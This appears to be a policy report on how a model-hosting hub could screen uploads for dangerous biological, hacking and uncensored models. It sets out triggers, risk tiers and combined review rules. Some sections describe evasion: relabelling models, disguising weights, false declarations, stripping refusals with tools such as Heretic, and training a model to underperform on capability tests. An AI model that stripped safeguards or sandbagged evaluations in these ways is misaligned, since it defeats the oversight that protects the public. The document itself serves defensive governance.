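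Language models also make specialised tools easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for large AI developers, warns that agents can help a user choose a biological tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results. Agents may also be able to reproduce part of a restricted tool's function from published papers and open software. The Forum argues that an agent and a tool together can have abilities that neither shows when tested alone.

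A hub has to use its size, lineage and capability checks to catch general language models, because a biological trigger will not flag them. Reviewers assessing a specialised tool should assume that its user has a capable AI agent, so they should no longer clear a tool on the grounds that only a trained bioinformatician could operate it.

### Why the domain alone is too broad

About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database, or roughly 275, have open weights. The database covers 19 or 20 months, so that is about 14 models a month, far fewer than the 2,400 uploads a day. But at the $60,000 assumed earlier for each expert review, reviewing all 14 would cost about $840,000 a month, nearly three times the example hub's whole review budget. The hub would also receive student projects, converted copies and fine-tunes that never appear in a paper.

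Most of that money would do very little to improve safety. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the database, and much of this work is ordinary medical research. To spend its budget well, the hub needs a way to rank biological models by how much they could contribute to serious harm.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published a suitable scale in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels and gives an example of each.

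| Level | Example | Who should get the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many kinds of protein or genome, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy that avoid existing immunity, and probably wouldn't work for other viruses | The same, with a reason for access |
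| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experimental data on what different variants do | The same, with a specific project |

Three further factors can raise a tool's level. The first is training on new experimental data that nobody else has, which may give a model abilities that no public model shares. The second is the ability to produce designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that the designs work. The third is generality, because a model that works across many organisms has more possible misuses than one that handles a single protein.

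Carter and Butchello based the framework on case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop. They acknowledge that the field has no established method for assigning levels, so two reviewers might well disagree about the same model. The framework's access rules are also stricter than current practice. A general protein model such as ESM-2 seems to fit level 2, which would put it behind a registration page, but anyone can download it now. A hub can use the levels to decide what to review without adopting the access rules.

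### The 2025 risk index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, had already tried to score individual tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out the method of their 2025 index in six steps. The team defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and then searched for examples. A literature search found 890, experts suggested 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give 1,107.)

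The team next picked 367 tools that might be at the frontier, then narrowed these to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. After surveying where and when developers had released the tools, the team assessed each of the 57 for capabilities relevant to misuse, maturity and availability. Finally, it combined these assessments into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the index put 13 tools in its red category, which calls for action, and 15 in amber. The other 29, or 51%, needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report no correlation in the index between a tool's dangerous capabilities and its accessibility, so a hub can't assume that developers restrict access to the most worrying models.

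The team chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the 23% in the red category can't be generalized to all biological models. The share among all 1,131 is probably much lower. Even among these advanced tools, about half raised no immediate concern in the index, but a domain trigger with no second step would send those to expert review too.

A hub can't copy the red tools onto its own list of flagged models, because the index doesn't name them. Manlangit and colleagues interpret the omission as a deliberate effort to avoid pointing people to dangerous tools. That seems sensible, but it leaves a hub without the information it most needs. RAND plans to share detailed results from its successor project with trusted governments, and a large hub would have a good case for similar confidential access. The project should also include an automated system that reads technical descriptions and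 suggests which tools experts should examine first, and a calculator developers can use to assess their own models.

### A two-step trigger

The first step is to detect the domain. Any one of the signs in the earlier table is enough, because the result is only a short set of questions. The second step asks the uploader for facts about the model:

1. Did you choose training data about pathogens or toxins, beyond what general databases contain?
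2. Does any of that data measure how changes to a pathogen or toxin affect what it does, and is any of it unpublished?
3. Can the model propose new sequences or molecules, and has anyone tested them in a laboratory?
4. Does the model work across many organisms, or only on a narrow group?

If the first question asked about "any pathogen data", it would catch almost every protein model, because the Protein Data Bank and UniProt contain many proteins from pathogens.

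The second question draws on five data levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues, which sort data on viruses by how much it could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which measures what a virus or its parts do. The highest level covers data on variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus.

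Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs functional data to learn the most worrying abilities, because biology is too complicated to predict from sequences alone. They note evidence against this, as several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without any functional data. A hub should therefore not clear a model just because it was trained only on sequences. Their levels also cover only viruses, so the questions here include toxins and other pathogens.

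| Answers | What the hub does |
|---|---|
| No special pathogen or toxin data, and narrow predictions | Publishes the model and includes it in random checks |
| No special pathogen or toxin data, but a general model that can propose new designs | Publishes after a quick test, and asks the same questions about its descendants |
| Pathogen or toxin data, but no functional measurements | Limits access to identified users while an expert reads the documentation |
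| Functional data about dangerous pathogens or toxins | Holds the model for a full expert review |
| No answer | Treats the model as if it belonged in the third row |

Suppose a university group uploads a model that predicts whether two proteins will bind to each other. Its vocabulary has 33 entries and its weights match ESM-2, so the first step identifies it as biological. The group answers that it used public protein structures without specially selecting pathogens, and that the model scores each pair and doesn't propose new proteins. The model fits NTI's level 1, and the hub publishes it within minutes.

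Another group uploads a model with the same vocabulary, parameter count and base. Its training data were genomes of dangerous pathogens and the group's own laboratory measurements of how variants behave. The first step gives the same result as before. But the answers to the first two questions put the model at level 4, so the hub holds it for review even if it only makes predictions and designs nothing. A reliable predictor can be dangerous because a user can rank many candidates with it. RAND reports that several of the red tools had predictive functions of this kind.

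An expert can read a model's paper and answers in about half a day, which costs $500 at the rate assumed earlier. Doing this for all 14 models a month would cost $7,000, or about 2% of the example hub's budget. Even if 23% of them then needed a full review, which is surely too high, that would mean about three full reviews a month, and the hub can afford five.

The quick test in the second row is the weakest part of the scheme. The benchmarks that hubs can run on chat models consist of questions in English, which a protein model can't answer, and Aharony finds little published work that directly measures the dangerous abilities of biological models. Until better tests exist, the hub will depend mostly on experts reading documentation.

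A hub can check some of an uploader's answers by asking a trusted laboratory to compare the upload with its base model. In the Evo 2 experiment, such a comparison showed that fine-tuning had made the model better at predicting human viruses that were not in its training data. If a supposed drug-discovery model had become much better at predicting pathogen sequences, its uploader would need to explain why. The laboratory could keep the test sequences and send the hub only a score.

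### The burden on academic groups

Universities make the vast majority of the biological models in Epoch AI's database. Few universities have a compliance department, and a doctoral student who wants to publish a model alongside a paper may have nobody to ask about biosecurity. Critics can reasonably say that this trigger puts the most work on poorly funded researchers, while a company that keeps its model private avoids it.

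Delays can also lead to deaths. The March 2026 blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* suggests that the proposed data levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Studies of how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells or avoid antibodies were essential for vaccines and treatments, and they produced the kind of functional data that the higher levels cover.

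Supporters of the data levels reply that the restrictions are narrow. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on some biological data. The proposal would keep most data open and lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exception makes less sense for models, because the weights will still be available when the outbreak is over. A hub could instead give identified researchers immediate access and move the model to the front of the review queue.

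The burden would be small for most academic groups. The four questions cover facts that the developers already know and will usually have described in their paper, so answering them is much easier than writing a risk assessment. The few groups that face a long review will have worked with data on dangerous pathogens, and many will already be used to laboratory safety rules.

The fairness problem is harder when the hub limits access to identified users. Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions and that researchers in poorer countries may struggle to pass them. They recommend flexible criteria and a person who can consider unusual cases. They also suggest letting people use a model through a hosted service without downloading it, which helps users who lack the hardware to run it and lets the host watch for misuse. Offering this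 service free for restricted models would partly compensate the groups the hub had delayed.

### Chemistry and cybersecurity

A similar first step works for chemical models. Many represent molecules as short strings of symbols for atoms and bonds, so their vocabularies are easy to recognise, and ChEMBL is a common training dataset. Small-molecule design is one of the eight categories in the risk index.

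The second step works less well. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules and got tens of thousands of candidates within hours. But drug developers need to predict toxicity to avoid it, so a question about toxicity data would flag a large share of harmless models. A hub would do better to ask whether the training data focused on chemical weapons or similarly dangerous substances, though a general drug-discovery model can be misused even without such data.

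Even the first step fails for cybersecurity, because hacking skill comes from ordinary code and English, which nearly every language model learns, so the files contain no special vocabulary. The models best at hacking are often general ones. Teran writes that the most striking gains in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release, were in cybersecurity. A hub can search model cards and datasets for hacking terms, but otherwise it has to rely on size, lineage and automated hacking tests. Those tests are far more developed than the ones for biological models.

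### What it takes to evade the trigger

An uploader can relabel a biological model in a minute by removing the tags, leaving out the datasets and describing the model as a general sequence predictor. This removes the first two signs in the table but not the others.

Hiding the vocabulary takes more work, because the uploader has to change how the model represents its input and then give users a program that translates between the new form and the usual one. Standard software will no longer work with the model, so fewer people will use it. The change also leaves the model's weights as they were, so comparing them with ESM-2's can still find a match. An honest developer has little reason to publish a model with an unreadable vocabulary, so a hub can hold such a model until somebody explains the vocabulary.

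A developer who trains a new model can avoid the problem by choosing a general vocabulary from the start. Evo 2 shows that this need not make a genome model less capable. This approach requires planning and a complete training run, but at the low end of Epoch AI's compute range, that run would take only about a day on one graphics processor. The test with hidden letters would still identify such a model, so the hub should run that test on small uploads that have no clear purpose.

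Lying about the training data is the easiest way to get through the second step, and the model's files will rarely reveal the lie. Comparing the model with its base model may catch some false answers, and a published paper may contradict others. Someone who trains a dangerous model in private, writes no paper and answers every question falsely has a fair chance of getting the model published. The trigger will mostly catch researchers who have built a more dangerous model than they realised and are willing to describe it accurately.

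## Reading the declared purpose and the model card

The questions for biological models depend on honest answers, and so does any trigger based on what uploaders write about their models. Such a trigger still catches many models, because most people who publish a model without refusals want others to find it.

### Keywords, classifiers and forms

The simplest check is to search names, tags and cards for words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a common term for a model that someone has edited to stop it refusing requests. A hub can also have a language model read the whole card and judge what the upload is for. Another option is to ask the uploader to fill in a short form before publishing.

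| Form of trigger | Cost for 2,400 uploads a day | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Almost nothing | Uploads that use a listed word | New slang, unlisted languages, bland names |
| Language model reading the card | About $5 | Descriptions that avoid the listed words, training datasets known to be harmful | Blank or misleading cards |
| Short form | About 80 hours of uploaders' time | Facts that uploaders would otherwise leave out | False answers |

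The $5 assumes cards of 2,000 tokens and a price of $1 per million tokens. The 80 hours assumes two minutes per form.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 2,436 language models, half of them uncensored, meaning they lacked working safeguards. A keyword search of the models' metadata sorted 74.2% of them correctly, and a language model reading the same metadata sorted 85.4%. The paper's method, UFinder, reached 98.9% by also using each model's declared parents and training datasets. For example, the card of one Mistral fine-tune doesn't mention safeguards, but it names a dataset known to contain harmful material.

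These scores probably overstate how well all three methods work. Every uncensored model in the test came either from a public directory of such models or from uploads already tagged "uncensored", so the test included few models whose uploaders had not disclosed that they were uncensored. UFinder also mislabelled Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored, although it is a Meta model with safety training, whose card warns about unpredictable output. A hub that repeated this mistake would send models to review because their developers had documented risks. Some uploaders might also write text intended to mislead the classifier, so the hub should let the classifier add uploads to the review queue but never clear them.

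A form can ask for facts that a card often lacks, such as what the model is for, which model it started from, whether anyone removed or weakened its refusals, and whether its training data included material chosen to teach hacking or weapons-related skills. An uploader who reports biological data would get the follow-up questions for biological models. The form should allow "don't know", because people who convert other people's models often can't answer. Uploaders who publish thousands of conversions could submit one standing declaration instead of a form for each.

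According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, Hugging Face already requires uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terrorist content. A form would create a record of those steps.

### Two counts of uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the security firm 10a Labs published in September 2026, covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for 43 terms strongly associated with removed safeguards and 12 that were more ambiguous, including terms in Chinese and Japanese. They also collected everything published by 15 accounts known for uncensored models. They then used GPT-5 to classify the resulting 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360, or 70%.

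| Kind of repository | Number | Share | What a hub could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 | 28% | Look up the base model's test results |
| Compressed copy | 8,164 | 66% | Apply the parent's verdict |
| Merge | 547 | 4% | Run a short test |
| Dataset | 178 | 1% | Watch for models trained on it |

A keyword search takes almost no effort, so it would make a good first filter if it were right about 70% of the time. However, the 70% figure is only a rough estimate of the keywords' precision, because some candidates came from the account crawls and may not have contained any listed word, and nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement. The figure also measures success at finding removed safeguards, not dangerous capability.

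The study can't measure recall, because a model with a bland name from an unknown account would not have entered the candidate list. Watching known accounts has limited value, since 61% of the 1,055 or more producers had published just one uncensored model. Checking the list against another keyword-based count wouldn't reveal the missing models either, because both counts would tend to miss the same blandly named uploads.

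A hub would have to test randomly chosen language models to estimate recall. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so loading 5,000 would take at least 833 machine-hours, or a little over eight hours on 100 machines. If 1% of the models were uncensored, the hub would find about 50 and could count how many its keywords had caught. This would estimate recall to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell a good keyword list from a bad one.

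Keyword lists also go out of date. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, automated the process of removing refusals from models. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Originals averaged about 89 a month before the tool and about 338 afterwards. A list written in October wouldn't have included the tool's name, though many of these models probably carry an older term as well.

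At the early 2026 peak, uploaders published 879 to 1,077 uncensored models a month, counting copies, or roughly 33 a day. These made up a little over 1% of the example hub's uploads. High precision is much harder to achieve at that share than in Lin and colleagues' test, where half the models were uncensored. If UFinder misclassified 1.15% of uncensored models and 1.15% of all other models, it would catch nearly all 33 each day but also flag about 27 others, a precision of about 55%.

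This would still be affordable. The hub can apply the parent model's verdict to compressed copies, which leaves about 11 originals a day. At 70% precision, it would have to check 16 candidates to find them. Giving each a $50 test would cost $800, or 8% of the daily budget.

In August 2025, Lin and colleagues published a count of 11,598 uncensored language models. They examined 17,104 candidates, mostly gathered with 15 search terms, using data updated to 1 July 2025, and they regard the count as a lower bound. They compare it with more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, but that total dates from June 2024, and they didn't classify all of those models.

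The difference between 11,598 and 12,360 is little evidence of growth, because the studies used different definitions. Lin and colleagues included base models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had almost 20 million downloads. 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed.

Only 1,916 of the 11,598, or 16.52%, carried Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" warning. Hugging Face's documentation describes the warning as a repository tag that produces a pop-up visitors can click through. Uploaders can add the tag themselves, and staff sometimes propose it, as no-mad did for one model in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. The 16.52% therefore reflects voluntary labelling as well as moderation, although Lin and colleagues treat the warning as a sign that the hub had identified a policy violation. Some uncensored models may not need an adult-content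 warning, but the low figure suggests that an optional form would get few answers.

Hugging Face has grown more than fourfold since the June 2024 total. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. This count is narrower than either study's, so it isn't evidence of a decline. One account in the 10a Labs data, with 936 compressed copies, has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs notes that other accounts still host many of the same models.

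### Removed refusals and dangerous capability

Most uncensored models are probably harmless by the standard of a capability review. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues sorted their models by declared function and found 3,446 for sexual role-play and 413 (3.6% of the total) for offensive cybersecurity. A hub may have good reasons to restrict sexual content, but doing so doesn't require expertise in weapons.

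Lin and colleagues' tests measured models' willingness to answer harmful requests more than their knowledge. The researchers gave 106 models 55 harmful requests each. The uncensored models answered 69% of them, compared with 23% for the others. Language models then rated the answers for harmfulness, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. One application in the study imitates Hitler's speeches and answered nearly every hateful prompt. It runs on a model with 410 million parameters, which is very unlikely to help much with a cyberattack.

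Some uncensored models have a capable base. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, argues that removing refusals only turns a model "into an answering machine". That seems roughly right, but it isn't reassuring when the base model can write exploits.

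The way an uploader removed the refusals matters too. Of Lin and colleagues' models, 548 came from editing the part of the network that produces refusals, which adds no new knowledge. Another 454 came from training on harmful data, which might add some. A hub could therefore keep two keyword lists. For words such as "abliterated", it would only look up the base model's results. For words that advertise hacking or weapons skills, it would run a quick test in that area, whatever the base model. The hub should not automatically remove models that match, since security teams use them too.

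### Harmless descriptions

A model with an innocent description may still have harmful uses. In June 2026, AI Forensics collected up to 100 popular Hugging Face apps, known as Spaces, for each of 14 tasks. It used a language model to read the source code of the apps that produced images or video. Only 3% of these contained code to check the output, and none checked users' requests. AI Forensics also gave nine models behind prominent image-editing apps a plain request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

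The organisation then ran its own image-editing apps for a week. The apps returned an error message instead of an image and recorded 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Nothing in the apps' descriptions advertised sexual use, so a keyword trigger would not have distinguished them from ordinary photo editors.

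AI Forensics published these findings in July 2026, and officials reacted within days. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked what review Hugging Face had applied before such apps became public. The European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, which would apply from 2 December 2026 if the Council of the EU also adopted it. Hosts may therefore have to test some image models whatever their model cards contain.

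### Should an empty card trigger review?

Most model cards contain little that would help a reviewer. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza et al., 2025) examined 456,545 usable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024 and found evaluation documentation for 15.9% and documentation of risks or limitations for 2.2%. These figures exclude placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically. Individuals had contributed about 88% of the models, and few of these contributors have colleagues to help with a risk assessment.

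The number of uploads an empty-card trigger would hold depends on what counts as empty. The table applies the 2024 rates to 2,400 uploads a day. The first row uses Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen's finding that at least 36% of models had no card.

| What is missing | Share of models | Uploads held per day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole card | At least 36% | About 860 |
| Evaluation documentation | 84.1% | About 2,020 |
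| Risk documentation | 97.8% | About 2,350 |

Even the narrowest definition of an empty card would produce a queue of 860 uploads, seven times the example hub's current 122. Holding these uploads would make sense only if models with empty cards were much more likely to be dangerous than other models, and there is little reason to think so. If they are equally likely, reviewing them would on average find no more dangerous models than reviewing 860 uploads picked at random.

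Some capable models also have sparse cards. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 models that had competed on a popular leaderboard and found that the odds of a card documenting risks were 53% lower for each standard deviation increase in the model's accuracy. This is a reason not to treat a missing risk section as a sign of an amateur project. The omission still isn't a useful trigger for review, because 97.8% of models lack a risk section.

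An uploader can have a language model fill an empty card with plausible text in seconds. It would be better for the hub to require a short form before publication. The form takes an honest uploader two minutes and gives the hub specific statements to check. The hub could then use a blank card to decide which of two otherwise similar uploads to examine first.

### Why uploaders advertise

Uploaders describe what their models do because users choose models by their descriptions. Lin and colleagues studied 52 web applications built on uncensored models. For 85% of the malicious services these applications offered, developers had chosen models whose declared functions closely matched the service.

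Advertising a model as uncensored also helps it spread, because other accounts make compressed copies that are easier to run at home. The account that disappeared after the 10a Labs study chose models to compress by looking for uncensoring terms in their names and metadata. Other accounts turned one producer's 192 originals into about 1,800 compressed copies. An uploader who avoided these terms would lose much of this distribution.

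People are much less open about uses that a site forbids. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". At the time, the site allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual depictions of them. Only 46 of these models were also tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work), while 4,998 had the vaguer tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders concealed the intended use to stay within the rules.

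In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Many now had names that didn't advertise their purpose, such as "LORA" or "Test model", but users still found them through a separate website, where they could look up a model's old name, old address or file hash.

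The same thing could happen with hacking models. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Another version from the same uploader, described only as abliterated, was still up in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't explain the decision, but other uploaders could easily conclude that they should leave out the word "cyber".

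### Keeping the trigger useful

If every match led to a ban or a long delay, uploaders could avoid the trigger by deleting a few words. They would lose some downloads, but a private forum or an outside index could replace many of them. Matches would then fall, which could look like success even if the number of dangerous uploads hadn't changed. Regular tests of randomly chosen models would show whether it had.

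The hub can delay this by publishing declared models sooner than undeclared ones. If an uploader declares an uncensored version of a base model that the hub has already cleared, the hub could publish it as soon as it has confirmed the base. If a random test finds an undeclared version, the hub could hold it until the uploader explains it. Large redistributors would benefit most from this rule. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs study, so agreements with a few such accounts would let the hub sort a large share of uploads without investigating them.

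A false answer on a compulsory form would be grounds for removal, like a false statement about a model's parents. The hub can check an answer about removed refusals by giving the upload and its base the same harmful requests. In Lin and colleagues' sample, models edited to remove refusals answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 12.5% for their bases. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so the uploader should have a chance to correct the form. If the uploader insists on an answer that the tests contradict, the hub can remove the model without proving that it is dangerous.

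A false statement should also affect how the hub treats the account. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that most of the users named in its earlier investigation apparently still had accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. The hub could test everything such users upload next and recheck their older models.

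Triage should search file and folder names as well as model cards. Transformer's 2025 investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, described a video model whose file name didn't reveal a sexual purpose, although it sat in a folder with many clearly pornographic models. For uploads with no such clues, a moderator can check the places where users look for models. The index of banned Civitai models, for example, listed file hashes, so a hub that obtained the list could have found every exact copy on its site.

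## Combining the triggers into a review queue

No single trigger finds every kind of dangerous model, so a hub needs one rule that combines its triggers and produces a queue short enough for its reviewers. Small sites can manage without such a rule. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that maintainers at OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision tools and models, review every contribution before publication, whereas Hugging Face, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub let any user upload. A hub with 2,400 uploads a day can't have people review them all, but it can run quick checks on every upload and send a small share to reviewers.

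### The order of the checks

The hub first makes sure that it can read the files, and asks the uploader for a standard format if it can't. It then takes five steps:

1. Remove copies. The hub compares file hashes with those of models it has already judged, and confirms quantized copies by repeating the quantization. A copy gets its parent's verdict and leaves the rule here. All other uploads go on to the remaining steps.
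2. Read the size from the header. The hub marks any model above its threshold, which is 10 billion parameters in this example, and counts an adapter together with its base.
3. Compare fingerprints with the flagged list and with cleared bases. A match with a flagged model sends the upload to review. A match with a cleared base cancels the size mark, because size is a trigger for original models only.
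4. Detect biological models from their vocabulary, architecture and ancestry. The uploader then answers the four questions about training data and abilities, and the answers decide whether an expert looks at the model.
5. Classify the card and the form. This step adds uploads that name a flagged parent, advertise hacking or weapons skills, or have had their refusals removed from a base that nobody has judged. It never takes an upload out of the queue.

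The hub checks for copies first because a matching hash is conclusive and makes the later steps unnecessary. The fingerprint comparison needs the tensor shapes from the header, so it has to follow the size check. The model card comes last because it contains only the uploader's own claims, and by then the hub has enough information about the weights to catch false ones. An upload that sets off an early trigger still goes through the later steps, because they cost a few cents and show reviewers whether to start with the hacking tests or the biology questions.

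Testing only the uploads that the triggers pick out saves more. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, similarly recommends a sensitive first test for everyone and a more expensive, more specific one for those who test positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that this is as accurate as running both tests on everyone and requiring both to be positive. With the earlier rule, which has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the hub would run 122 capability tests a day instead of 2,400.

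### Any one, both, or a score

Suppose two triggers have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and that their errors are independent. If either trigger is enough to send an upload to review:

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)  and  false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If both triggers must agree:

recall = r₁ × r₂  and  false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

For example, if one trigger has 70% recall and 3% false positives and another has 60% and 2%, flagging uploads that set off either one gives 88% recall and 4.9% false positives. Requiring both gives 42% recall and 0.06% false positives. This shrinks the queue from about 120 uploads a day to 2, but the hub misses more than half of the dangerous models.

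Böttcher and colleagues suggest the "any one" rule for a disease with two circulating versions, such as influenza A and B, where each test detects only one. Similarly, a small model trained on virus genomes trips only the biology trigger and a huge general model trips only the size trigger, so a hub that required both triggers would miss both models. However, false positives accumulate under the "any one" rule. Five independent triggers that each flag 1% of harmless uploads would together flag 4.9% of them.

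Requiring agreement makes sense when two checks measure the same thing, such as a quick fingerprint match followed by a comparison of the full weights. With three such checks, the hub could go by the majority. If each had 80% recall and 5% false positives and they erred independently, a two-out-of-three rule would raise recall to 90% and cut false positives to 0.7%.

Rules can also mix "and" with "or". There are 256 ways to turn three yes-or-no results into one verdict, and Böttcher and colleagues searched them all for three COVID-19 antigen tests. One of the most efficient rules counted a patient as positive if the third test was positive or if both of the others were. A hub could likewise queue an upload for review if it has a confirmed match with a flagged model, or if it shows two weak signs together, such as an inconclusive fingerprint score and a blank model card.

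A weighted score is the most flexible option:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the result of one trigger and each w is its weight. The hub could estimate the weights from past reviews by logistic regression, but it would need many confirmed dangerous models to do this well, and at first it would have very few. Uploaders could also exploit the score if a reassuring card can offset a suspicious fingerprint. Bin Adil and Aamir ruled out negative weights in their tool partly because an adversary could exploit them. A hub should do the same, and nothing the uploader writes should lower the score. For now, it seems better to use the "any one" rule to decide which models enter the queue and a score to decide which ones reviewers look at first.

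### Why triggers fail together

The formulas above assume that triggers make independent errors, which real triggers rarely do. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from bowel cancer, where patients took the same stool test twice. The first test found nine of ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting either positive result would have raised the detection rate from 90% to 99%, but it stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer. Ten cases are very few, but the false positives followed the same pattern among 1,299 patients without cancer. Independent errors would have given 18.9% of them at least one false positive, and the actual figure was 13.6%.

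If ρ is the correlation between the two triggers' results on dangerous uploads, the correction is:

c = ρ × √(r₁(1 − r₁) × r₂(1 − r₂))

The hub subtracts c from the recall of the "any one" rule and adds it to the recall of the "both" rule. It adjusts the false-positive rates in the same way, using f₁, f₂ and the correlation on harmless uploads. The table shows the results for the two triggers in the example, with 2 dangerous uploads a day and an assumed correlation of 0.5 on both dangerous and harmless uploads.

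| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Queue per day | Dangerous uploads missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one, independent | 88% | 4.9% | 120 | 88 |
| Any one, correlated | 77% | 3.7% | 91 | 170 |
| Both, independent | 42% | 0.06% | 2 | 423 |
| Both, correlated | 53% | 1.3% | 31 | 341 |

Correlation between the triggers nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that the "any one" rule misses. It also makes the "both" rule's queue about fourteen times as long, because a harmless upload that trips one trigger often trips the other.

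Whatever the correlation between the triggers, recall under the "any one" rule is at least that of the better trigger, here 70%. It can exceed the figure for independent triggers if the triggers tend to catch different models, as size and biology triggers do. Adding a trigger for a danger the rule doesn't yet cover therefore usually helps more than adding another for a danger it already covers.

Triggers mostly fail together because the uploader controls several of them. An uploader with something to hide can leave out the parent model, the datasets and the purpose all at once. The next table compares how much control the uploader has over each trigger.

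| Trigger | Who controls the information | Effort needed to avoid it | What the uploader gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | Uploader | A line of text | Nothing |
| Declared parent | Uploader | A line of text | Visibility on the parent's page |
| Declared purpose | Uploader | A few words | Some downloads |
| Answers about biological data | Uploader | A false statement | The account, if the hub finds out |
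| File hash | Hub, from the file | Any change to the file | Nothing, but the fingerprint still matches |
| Size | Hub, from the header | Minutes to make it unreadable, or a new training run to make it smaller | Convenience for users, or some ability |
| Biological vocabulary | Hub, from the tokenizer | A redesigned input format, or a new model | Compatibility with standard software |
| Weight fingerprint | Hub, from the weights | Some programming to disguise the weights, or distillation into a new model | Little if disguised, some ability if distilled |
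| Capability test | Hub, by running the model | Training the model to do badly on the test | Possibly some ability |

The four triggers that the uploader controls offer little more protection against a determined person than one of them would. The triggers that the hub computes are harder to avoid together. Hiding a model's ancestry doesn't reduce its parameter count, and neither change affects its score on a hacking test. Bin Adil and Aamir combine several kinds of weight comparison so that an evader has to defeat each of them.

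### A day of 2,400 uploads

The next table applies the rule to one day's uploads. Its rates are all assumptions, which a hub would replace with its own figures. The flagged list holds ten models of average popularity. About 460 Qwen models together gain about 195 derivatives a day, so ten such models would gain about four derivatives a day, one of them a quantized copy.

| Step | Uploads checked | Assumed rate | Result | Sent to review |
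|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2,400 | 20% are copies of models already judged | 479 published, 1 restricted | 0 |
| Size | 1,920 | 1% exceed 10 billion parameters and match no cleared base | 19 large originals | 19 |
| Fingerprints | 1,920 | 3 real descendants, 0.1% false matches per comparison, 5% of which survive a full comparison | 22 matches, then 4 | 4 |
| Biology | 1,920 | 0.5% are biological, and one in five of those needs an expert | 10 biological models | 2 |
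| Card and form | 1,920 | 2% mention removed refusals, hacking or weapons, and half of those need only a look at the base's results | 38 uploads | 19 |
| All steps | 2,400 | 4 uploads trip two triggers | | 40 |

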